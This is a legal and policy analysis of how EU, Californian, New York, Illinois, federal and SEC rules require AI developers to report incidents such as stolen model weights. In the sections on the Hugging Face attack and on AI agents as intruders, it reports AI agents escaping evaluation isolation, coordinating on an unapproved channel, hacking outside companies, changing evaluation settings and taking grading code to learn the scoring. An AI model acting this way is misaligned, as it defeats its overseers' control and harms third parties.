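The EU is revising its digital rules through two packages of amendments. Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on the AI Act package on 7 May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* reports that the package would postpone the cybersecurity requirements for one large group of high-risk AI systems until December 2027. The package would also centralise some enforcement in the AI Office, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*. Neither change removes the duty to report under Article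 55, which the AI Office began enforcing on schedule.

The Commission's broader Digital Omnibus proposal, which would also relax the GDPR's 72-hour rule, would create a single portal for incident reports. At present, a developer that lost weights and customer data in one attack might have to report to a privacy regulator, a CSIRT and the AI Office, each with its own form and deadline. ENISA would run the portal, where companies could use harmonised templates to report under the GDPR, NIS2, DORA, the Cyber Resilience Act and other laws, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. ENISA would build it on the platform it already runs for the Cyber Resilience Act.

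The trade association DIGITALEUROPE wants the portal to cover the AI Act too, and argues in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) that simplification cannot stop at the portal. If lawmakers leave the AI Act out, developers will still have to report a stolen model to the AI Office separately. The portal is not yet law, and the member states would prefer national entry points. Both versions would save companies paperwork without giving the public access to the reports.

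### What becomes public

If an intruder copied an AI lab's main model today, European officials could hear of it within days, whether or not the lab had public shareholders. This is a large change from 2023, when OpenAI told no authority about the intrusion into its employee forum. The lab would still not have to tell the public.

Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information in the reports. The Code's signatories may have to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model assessments, but not of their incident reports. Under NIS2, national authorities send ENISA anonymised, aggregated data every three months. They can also tell the public about a particular incident, or order the company to, when that is in the public interest. Journalists can ask the Commission for documents under the EU's freedom of information rules, but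 the exceptions for commercial interests and public security would probably cover most of a report about stolen model weights.

Confidentiality should make the reports more candid, because a developer can explain exactly how an intruder got in without revealing the method to other attackers. The Code's signatories also recognise that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this with the GDPR, where notifying a breach does not automatically lead to a penalty, but says it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice.

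Outsiders cannot check whether companies report everything they should, or whether the AI Office does anything useful with the reports. The office also depends on developers to notice incidents, and in the German wiki case neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the AI Office found the agents. A spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI eventually filed a report, but the Commission has not released the report or its date.

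## American incident-reporting laws for AI developers and their first test

In 2025 California became the first American state to require AI developers to report dangerous incidents to the government, whether or not they are publicly traded. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect a year later. Under all three, developers must report the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death, injury or a catastrophe. A lab might therefore have to report a theft to the EU's AI Office but not to the state where it is headquartered.

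### Who SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the computing used for later fine-tuning, according to the statute's text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The threshold is ten times the one in the EU's AI Act, so that law covers some models that SB 53 does not.

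A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Google DeepMind qualifies because of Alphabet's revenue. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks, secure unreleased weights and respond to critical safety incidents. A developer that lost its weights through careless security could therefore face a penalty for breaking its own framework, even if it didn't have to report the theft.

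Every frontier developer has to report critical safety incidents, but the state can fine only large developers that fail to do so. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. OpenAI expects to take in about that much revenue every fifteen minutes in 2026.

### What developers must report

The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to, modification of, or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
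- actual harm from a catastrophic risk, a term the statute defines separately
- a developer's loss of control over a frontier model, if this kills or injures someone
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it

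A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

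A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage under California's law, so a $20 billion loss in a listed developer's market value caused by the theft of its model weights would not count either. The same theft would very probably be material under the SEC's rules.

Only the last of the four categories can apply before anyone is harmed, and it covers a model that deceives its developer. If a person steals a copy of the weights and keeps it, the theft does not fall into any category.

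Suppose the intruder in the earlier example copies the weights on 1 March 2026 and an engineer notices on 20 March. On 1 October, criminals use the stolen model to attack a hospital, and a patient dies. If the developer learns on 10 October that its model was used, its report to California is due by 25 October, 238 days after the theft. A signatory of the EU's code of practice would have had to report by 25 March. The developer may never learn that its model was used, because it can't see what people do with a copy running on someone else's computers.

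Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it to the Office of Emergency Services, which also houses the state's cybersecurity centre. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The office asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. Counsel Stack's copy of the codified law shows that members of the public can submit reports too, but the office does not have to review them.

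The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The legislature justified the exemption by finding that the reports might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. After considering the risks to trade secrets and security, the office and the attorney general can pass reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government.

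From 1 January 2027 the office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. So few companies train models of this size that people in the industry could probably identify the developer if the report described a single incident in any detail. The report must also leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, so the first one may contain little more than the number of incidents, which may be zero.

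### How the harm requirement entered the bill

SB 53 was State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt to regulate frontier models. His earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to report a theft of model weights within 72 hours if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024 and appointed a group of experts to advise him. In June 2025 they recommended combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users.

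The first version of SB 53's reporting duty was broader than the one in SB 1047. According to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July, the bill defined a critical safety incident to include accessing, modifying or exfiltrating a model's weights without authorisation, even if nobody was hurt. Developers would have had to report such incidents to the attorney general within 15 days.

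By 5 September legislators had added the words "that results in death or bodily injury" to the weights category. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in its analysis for a second hearing, held six days later, that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", partly by limiting some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm. They had also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped independent audits, and made companies' assessments of risks from internal use confidential instead of public.

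The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists only trade and business groups as opponents, including TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. Anthropic supported the bill. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill. The Assembly passed it by 45 votes to 7 on 12 September, a week after the amendments, and the governor signed it on 29 September.

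The July wording was arguably too broad. It would have covered an employee who opened a weight file without permission and closed it again, and a state office that received many such reports might overlook an important one. But legislators could have excluded trivial cases without requiring an injury, either by limiting the duty to copies that left the company's control or by using the test from SB 1047. The category for deceptive models already requires only increased risk, not actual harm.

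The harm requirement also fits poorly with the law's stated purpose. In its findings, the legislature calls timely reports essential for informing the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". A stolen frontier model is an emerging risk until someone uses it to hurt people, and by then officials have lost most of the time they had to prevent the harm.

SB 53's whistleblower provisions define a critical safety incident more broadly. Their definition also includes unauthorised access to weights that results in "damage to, or loss of, property", and the model need not have used 10²⁶ operations. The broader definition doesn't widen the duty to report, but it helps determine which employees qualify for the law's special protections, which cover only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

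A security engineer in that position could tell the attorney general about a theft if she had reasonable cause to believe it revealed a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The state might therefore learn of stolen weights from an employee even when the company had no duty to report the theft. Her report would also be confidential.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature also started with a broader reporting duty. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which it passed in June 2025, required developers to report each "safety incident" to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division within 72 hours, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). Theft of a model's weights counted as a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

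Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. She said it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 aligned the law with California's. The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines the same four kinds of critical safety incident as SB 53, with the same condition that a theft of weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

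Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three laws share a "core regulatory template".

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of reporting duty | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| When access to or theft of weights counts | If it results in death or bodily injury | Same | Same |
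| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Normal deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours from having reason to believe that an incident occurred |
| Deadline for imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
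| Can the public request the report? | No | No | No |
| First anonymised summary | 2027 | 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) gives the start date for Illinois and says that many of the law's main obligations begin only in 2028. The reporting section sets no later date, so the reporting duty should begin when the Act takes effect.

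From January 2027, a developer that operates in all three states will have to meet the 72-hour deadline. In the hospital example, the New York and Illinois laws would have required a report by 13 October had they been in force. That is twelve days before California's deadline but more than seven months after the theft.

New York may eventually publish more than the others. Its new office can make rules, and the Act allows it to consider extra reporting or publication requirements, including for information after an incident. The Department of Financial Services also has experience, since it has for years required banks and insurers to report serious cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours. The office could probably require a public summary of each incident without new legislation, though it could not easily remove the injury requirement from the definition.

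Only Illinois requires yearly independent audits, which start in 2028. Under the state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor checks whether a large developer has complied with the law's framework and transparency requirements, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights, so an audit could reveal weaknesses that had allowed a theft. However, the developer can redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity, which would usually include a description of how someone stole its weights.

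Both states require large developers to file a disclosure statement naming their significant owners, and the requirement is stricter for private labs than for listed companies. If the developer or its ultimate parent is private, the statement must name everyone who has a stake of 5 per cent or more, or who held one in the previous five years. A listed company has to name only owners with a stake of at least 50 per cent. OpenAI will therefore have to tell state officials about investors that a listed rival could leave out, although securities rules make many large shareholdings in listed companies public.

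### The attack on Hugging Face

SB 53 faced its first serious test in July 2026, a little over six months after it took effect. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the outside world, but some got out and broke into Hugging Face. In an August investigation, the independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They appeared to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

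OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", but Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California concluded it fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

That conclusion is easy to follow for three of the four kinds of incident. Nobody is known to have died or been injured as a result of the agents' attack on Hugging Face's systems, and no one has reported damage anywhere near $1 billion. OpenAI had lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense, but under the statute a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

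The fourth category, which covers models that deceive their developer, is harder to judge. The agents coordinated through a channel that OpenAI had not approved. According to OpenAI's account, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November, five of them also ran commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. A prosecutor could describe this as subverting the developer's controls. OpenAI could answer that evading controls is not necessarily deception, or that the events took place in an evaluation. But the statute excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deceptive behaviour towards the developer, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking.

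Under the last condition, the behaviour must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents cooperated to attack a real company without being asked to, which looks like evidence of such a risk because the statute's definition includes unsupervised cyberattacks. The state could still reasonably think that an intrusion without physical harm fell far short of killing 50 people or destroying $1 billion of property. The statute doesn't specify how much the risk must increase, or from what baseline, so the next developer in this position will have little guidance beyond the state's answer on Hugging Face.

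SB 53 also places the duty to report on the developer of the model involved. Hugging Face was the victim, but it had no duty under the law to report an attack by another company's model. Only OpenAI could have been required to report to California, and it would have had to decide initially whether its own model's behaviour qualified.

According to Pho, Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047 instead of vetoing it and settling for a narrower law. SB 1047's reportable incidents included a model acting on its own in a way its user had not requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. That describes the attack better than anything in SB 53. OpenAI would still have had to judge whether the risk had increased, but it would not have needed to find an injury or a deception first.

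Between July and September Anthropic voluntarily disclosed similar incidents of its own, including one in which a model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. SB 53 would not have required a report without a death, an injury or deception aimed at Anthropic itself, and any report would have been confidential. The public therefore learned more from the disclosures than it would have if Anthropic had only complied with the law. But Anthropic chose when to disclose and what to include, and, as with the labs' earlier announcements, outsiders knew or could have found out that something had happened.

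### Demands for a stronger law

On 22 August, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI wanted the state to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards". The company had previously opposed the law, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. In August 2025, while the bill was before the legislature, OpenAI urged Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed up to federal or European ones.

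Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, likewise links the request to the attack. OpenAI may have sincerely changed its mind after seeing what its agents could do. It also had commercial reasons to ask, since inviting regulation can improve a company's reputation after an embarrassing incident, and a stricter law would bind its competitors too.

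The request came late in the legislative year. California's legislature finished its session on 31 August, nine days after Chen's report, and Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto the bills it had passed. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reviews the AI and privacy bills among them. There is no sign that SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident changed. In November, Ziosi wrote in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, that California still needed to get the government enough information about serious incidents.

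That report favours the law's general approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and the government checks their claims. The problem its contributors identify is serious for this approach, because officials can't verify a company's account of an incident they have never heard about. One contributor has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and another to Anthropic.

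SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This review doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so the legislature would have to revisit that on its own initiative. In New York and Illinois, by contrast, the officials who receive incident reports must include any recommended changes to the law in their yearly summaries, though the first of these is not due until 2028.

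On 16 November, California sued OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reports the state's claim that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The central allegation therefore concerns how OpenAI built and tested its models, which a court can examine even if the company had no duty to report the attack.

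The lawsuit may also produce more public information than the reporting system. If the case continues, the state can demand OpenAI's internal records, and some are likely to appear in court filings, much as the trial of Linwei Ding revealed how he had copied Google's files. But litigation is slow, a settlement could keep most of the evidence private, and the state could sue only over an incident it already knew about.

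### The federal law on critical infrastructure

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), a federal law, could cover stolen model weights even if no one is injured. It requires companies in vital sectors to report a serious incident to the cybersecurity agency CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred, and to report a ransom payment within 24 hours. Neither duty applies until CISA issues a final rule.

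A rule that CISA proposed in April 2024 would apply to any company in the country's 16 critical infrastructure sectors that is too big to count as a small business under federal standards, or that meets criteria for its sector. CISA expected the rule to cover about 316,000 organisations.

A large company that sells AI models as software or online services would very probably belong to the information technology sector, although AI development is not a sector of its own. The small-business limits for the software industry are tens of millions of dollars in yearly revenue, far below what OpenAI or Anthropic earns. The proposal's special criteria for information technology would also cover any company that knowingly supplies software or services to the federal government, as several AI developers have. A young lab with no products, little revenue and no government customers could fall outside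 the rule, even if it had trained a powerful model.

The proposal defines a reportable incident mainly by its effect on the company. One test is a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the company's systems. The theft of a frontier model's weights should meet this test, because secrecy is their main protection. In the running example, an engineer noticed the theft on 20 March. If the rule had been in force and the company had believed the engineer that day, it would have had to report the theft by 23 March. The theft of research secrets is less certain to meet the test, since a company could argue that losing a few documents was not substantial.

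CIRCIA, the federal law, places the reporting duty on the organisation that suffers the incident, whereas the state laws focus on the developer of the model. Under CIRCIA, Hugging Face would have to report an attack like the one it suffered if the company was large enough or otherwise met the criteria. OpenAI would have to report only what the agents did to its own systems, and only if that was substantial.

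CIRCIA reports would be confidential. They are exempt from freedom of information requests, and regulators can't use information obtained solely from a report to take enforcement action against the company that filed it. CISA must publish anonymised findings every quarter, more often than any of the three states. If CISA suspects a company has failed to report, it can ask for information, then issue a subpoena, and then refer the matter to the Justice Department.

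Each state can accept compliance with a federal reporting regime in place of its own, but CIRCIA is unlikely to qualify. The federal rule would have to be at least substantially equivalent to the state's and be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. CIRCIA covers attacks on infrastructure and has no category for a model that deceives its developer. Illinois also requires the federal regime to include independent audits. Developers will therefore probably have to file separate reports unless Congress passes a law written for AI.

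CISA was supposed to finish the rule by October 2025. It postponed the target to May 2026 and missed that date too. In November 2026 the final rule was still awaiting White House review. CIRCIA therefore did not yet require any company to report a theft, more than four and a half years after Congress passed it.

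## AI labs on the stock market in 2026

Since listing its shares on 19 November 2026, Anthropic has been required to announce any material theft of its Claude models' weights, even if nobody is harmed. No state law imposes this duty. Another of its duties as a newly listed company has not yet begun, because these duties start at different times.

### When each duty begins

Most of a company's registration statement, usually on Form S-1, is the prospectus for buyers of its shares. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a company that first submits drafts confidentially, as Anthropic did in June, must publish the statement and every draft at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors.

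The SEC's staff review the company's registration statement and declare it effective, usually on the day before trading starts. From then on, the company must file Form 8-K reports, including those under Item 1.05.

| Date | Step | Effect on disclosure of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Anthropic submits a confidential draft | None |
| 26 October 2026 | It publishes its registration statement | Investors can read about its risks, but it has no Form 8-K duty |
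| About 18 November 2026 | The statement takes effect | Form 8-K duties begin, and buyers can sue over errors in the prospectus |
| 19 November 2026 | Trading begins | No further change |
| 31 March 2027 | The first annual report is due | Anthropic must describe its cybersecurity under Item 106 |

The last date follows from Anthropic's status as a non-accelerated filer, which it marked on the form. Companies in this category, which includes newly listed ones, have 90 days after the end of their financial year to report.

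Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes a company liable if its registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contained a material misstatement when it took effect or omitted a material fact that it needed to include. Buyers do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, as they would under Rule 10b-5. The company cannot avoid liability by showing that it was careful, though its directors and underwriting banks can. In *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court limited these claims to people who can trace their shares to the registration statement. Tracing gets harder once employees start selling older shares on the same market.

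Some incidents will begin before a company becomes subject to the disclosure rules and be judged material afterward. Suppose Anthropic had discovered an intrusion on 10 November and concluded on 23 November that it was material. The Item 1.05 deadline runs from the date of that conclusion, so the company would probably have had to file by 30 November, allowing for Thanksgiving, even though the intrusion happened while it was private. People who bought shares in the offering might also argue that the prospectus should have mentioned the intrusion.

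Anthropic does not appear to have filed a report under Item 1.05 in its first two weeks as a listed company, but very few registrants file one in any two-week period.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Form S-1 has no section reserved for cyber incidents. WilmerHale's *Preparing for Cybersecurity Disclosure as a Public Company* explains that they may belong in the risk factors, the discussion of results, the description of the business, the legal proceedings or the accounts. When writing its risk factors, a company should consider how often it has suffered incidents, how serious they were and what risks come from its suppliers. It need not give details that would weaken its defences, but it should not present a risk as hypothetical once it has materialised, as the SEC accused Unisys of doing.

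The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing runs to 93 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The passages that attracted the most attention concern AI itself. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". SecurityWeek's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic also told investors its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz still thought the company was playing down the danger. His *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) draws ten main points from the filing, and none of them is about cybersecurity.

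Anthropic had several recent security incidents to consider, which a warning to investors about extinction would not cover. In April 2026, members of an online forum gained access to Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic had restricted it to selected organisations. They used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and located the model using details from a breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting start-up, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor or affected its own systems.

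An investor could reasonably want to know that outsiders had reached a restricted model through a supplier, even though using a model is different from copying its weights. Anthropic had to describe the episode if it was material in itself, or if omitting it would have made a general warning about suppliers misleading. The company could argue that press coverage had already made the episode part of the "total mix" of information.

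Anthropic's ordinary shareholders can sell their shares if they dislike what they learn about a breach, but they cannot replace the directors. A company owned by Anthropic's founders holds a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust elects the majority of the board.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct materially affects. That status does not change the SEC's materiality test, but it would make it easier for the directors to justify announcing a theft that endangered the public more than the share price.

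The SEC normally waits at least 20 business days after a registration takes effect before publishing its staff's letters to the company and the company's replies. From mid-December, investors may be able to read Anthropic's correspondence and learn more about how it prepared its disclosures and whether the staff asked about past intrusions.

### The Cathedral intrusion

On 26 October, the day Anthropic published its registration statement, the Washington Post reported that the start-up Cathedral had got into Anthropic's internal systems. The newspaper had seen a draft of Cathedral's report. According to *Former DOGE Staffers’ New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026), Cathedral's founders are four former members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. Cathedral sells AI security tools, and investors have valued it at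 $1.4 billion.

Cathedral was working within Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find security flaws. Anthropic says the researchers first spent several days trying to break into its own software and failed. They then turned to commercial software that Anthropic and other companies use for administration and sales. Cathedral's AI agents found a way through it to sensitive information in less than 12 hours.

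| | Cathedral's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents reached | Meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, some about advanced AI models | Limited parts of the sales, personnel and IT systems, including business contacts and basic user account records |
| What stayed out of reach | – | Customers' conversations with Claude, source code and model weights |
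| How Cathedral behaved | It accessed as little data as possible, following good research practice | It broke the programme's rules and did not disclose everything it had done |
| What the intrusion means | A "wake-up call for every company in America" | Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security |

The two accounts conflict less than the tone of the dispute suggests, because Slack messages and meeting transcripts could well fall within "limited parts" of a company's IT systems. The contents of the messages about advanced models are important but unknown. If employees were discussing training methods, Cathedral had reached the same kind of material that a hacker took from OpenAI's employee forum in 2023.

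凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the Post's story, states that Anthropic's monitoring flagged part of the intrusion before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day. Cathedral disclosed its findings through the bounty programme earlier in October and told the software's vendor, whose name it withheld for security reasons. Anthropic informed federal officials, disabled the software until the vendor confirmed a fix, and said it had found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws.

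Both companies had an interest in how the story came across. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Cathedral sells protection against this kind of attack and had recently won contracts from three federal agencies. One of its founders, Gavin Kliger, had been the Pentagon's chief data officer and was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic earlier in the year. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the Post's request and thought Cathedral had found a significant problem. He said every company struggles to control the outside software connected to its systems, but Anthropic could have done better.

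### What the law required, and what it would require now

In October Anthropic did not yet have to file Form 8-K reports, and publishing a registration statement did not change that. It did have to consider whether the prospectus would be misleading if it left out the intrusion, and it had more than three weeks to amend the registration statement before it took effect.

Privacy law probably required little disclosure. Salaries, job offers and business contacts are not on California's list of personal information, unless the files also contained something like a Social Security or bank account number. The GDPR covers the records of European users and contacts, but Anthropic could argue that the risk to them was too low to require notification, because the intruders were security researchers who said they had minimized their access. California's SB 53 did not apply, because nobody had reached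 a model's weights or suffered an injury. Anthropic seems to have informed federal officials voluntarily, and the public found out because the Post obtained Cathedral's draft.

If the intrusion happened today, Anthropic would have to assess it under Item 1.05. The company would find it hard to deny that at least part of the activity was unauthorised, because it says Cathedral broke the rules of the bounty programme. A hack that stayed within those rules would arguably not be an "unauthorized occurrence", since the programme gives researchers permission to attack. The definition covers systems a company uses as well as those it owns, so it would not help Anthropic that the flaw was in somebody else's software.

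Anthropic would then probably conclude that the intrusion was immaterial. According to Mowshowitz, the company had $131 billion on hand, so the cost of investigating and changing a few systems would be trivial. Investors also bought its shares in a record offering less than a month after the story appeared. This is only weak evidence that they considered the intrusion unimportant, because nobody knows what they would have paid otherwise. Anthropic could report such an incident voluntarily under Item 8.01, but a stock market listing alone would not have guaranteed that the public learned of Cathedral.

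Anthropic's managers would find it very difficult to call the theft of its model weights immaterial if the theft cost the company $2 billion a year. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent, which works out at about $7.4 billion of adjusted operating profit over a year. The loss would take away 27 per cent of that profit, compared with 1.6 per cent of Alphabet's operating income. The adjusted figure leaves out some costs, so the comparison probably understates the harm to Anthropic.

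### AI agents as intruders

When the SEC adopted its definition of a cybersecurity incident in 2023, it mentioned AI mainly as a tool that could help attackers write malicious code. It did not discuss a developer's own AI agent exceeding its permissions, which had happened at both OpenAI and Anthropic by 2026. Whether such an event meets the definition depends on whose computers the agent puts at risk.

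An agent that misbehaves on its developer's own computers can probably cause a cybersecurity incident under the disclosure rules, because the definition does not require a human attacker or malice. When OpenAI's agents changed the company's evaluation settings in July, they threatened the integrity of its systems, which is enough to meet the definition. OpenAI was not a registrant, so it did not have to file a disclosure.

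A company that gives an agent a password does not approve everything the agent does with it, just as Google did not approve Linwei Ding's uploads by letting him use its files. A lawyer for a listed developer would therefore have a weak case for calling the episode a software fault rather than an intrusion on the grounds that the company had given the agent its access.

An attack on someone else is harder to fit into the definition, because an occurrence counts only if it jeopardises "a registrant's" systems or information. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they worked through OpenAI's systems but mainly endangered Hugging Face's. They also compromised a customer of the computing company Modal Labs, according to a Reuters report carried by WDEZ. Taken literally, "a registrant's" could include another listed company's systems, but it more naturally means those of the registrant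 making the report. That reading fits the purpose of Item 1.05, which is to tell shareholders what has happened to their own company.

| What the agent does | Is it an incident for a listed developer? | Is it an incident for anyone else? |
|---|---|---|
| Changes settings or reads restricted files on the developer's computers | Probably | Usually not |
| Copies its own weights to an outside server | Yes | Possibly for the cloud provider |
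| Breaks into another company | Only if it also endangers the developer's systems | Yes, for the victim |
| Deletes a customer's records while working for that customer | Only if the records are on systems the developer owns or uses | Yes, for the customer |

In every row, a company would have to file only if it was a registrant and the incident was material to it.

A victim may learn of a breach months after it happens, as Anthropic's own cases show. After OpenAI disclosed the July attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, according to Sophos, a security company. It found three in which Claude had broken into a real organisation, the earliest in April. Neither Anthropic nor the victims discovered the breaches until the last week of July, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), although the headline of Chan (2026), *Anthropic discloses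 that Claude broke out of its cage*, implies that one of the three victims had noticed something.

Any of those victims that was a listed company had to assess the incident once it learned of it, perhaps three months after the break-in. Anthropic declined to name the organisations, so outsiders cannot check whether any of them had to report the incident to shareholders. If Anthropic had been listed, it would probably not have had to file under Item 1.05 for the three attacks, because they did not endanger its own systems or information. It might have had to mention them elsewhere, such as under risk factors or, if a victim sued, under legal proceedings.

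Even when an agent's conduct meets the definition of a cybersecurity incident, the developer must decide whether it matters to investors. Agents may overstep their instructions many times a day, usually with trivial results. The rules allow a company to treat most of these events as immaterial, but related occurrences count together. The actions of hundreds of agents cooperating towards one goal would therefore look like a single incident. Investors might also care about a small event if it suggested that the developer could not control a product it was selling to other businesses.

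WilmerHale advises companies to identify the staff most likely to notice an incident and teach them how to report it. At most companies these people work in IT or security, but at an AI developer they may be researchers reading experiment transcripts, who might see an agent's escape as an interesting result and not think to report it to the lawyers.

### SpaceX and OpenAI

In June, Axios's *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that three American companies might list that year at valuations above $1 trillion. SpaceX and Anthropic listed, but OpenAI did not.

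SpaceX, which owns the former xAI, has had to file Form 8-K reports since its listing in June. If someone stole the weights of its Grok models, SpaceX's managers would have to decide whether the theft was material. Because the company also launches rockets and sells satellite internet access, they could argue, as Alphabet's managers could, that the loss was small for the group. SpaceX will give its first yearly description under Item 106 in its annual report for 2026.

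Anthropic, one of the two new registrants, rents computing power from the other, SpaceX. An intrusion into one of the data centres involved could be an incident for both companies, and each would have to judge whether it was material. At the start of the year, neither would have had to consider announcing such an intrusion publicly.

OpenAI was also preparing a confidential IPO filing in June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Even if OpenAI has since submitted a draft, its present duties are the same, because a confidential draft does not make a company a registrant. OpenAI can therefore still decide whether to tell the public about a theft of research secrets.

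Two recent incidents show what a listing would and would not change. Yildirim notes that in September an ethical hacker exposed flaws that gave access to several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. If OpenAI had been listed, it would have had to assess that incident. In October the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. Neither a hidden microphone nor the conversation it records is part of a company's information systems, so even a listed developer could lose its most valuable research secrets this way without having a cybersecurity incident under the SEC's definition.

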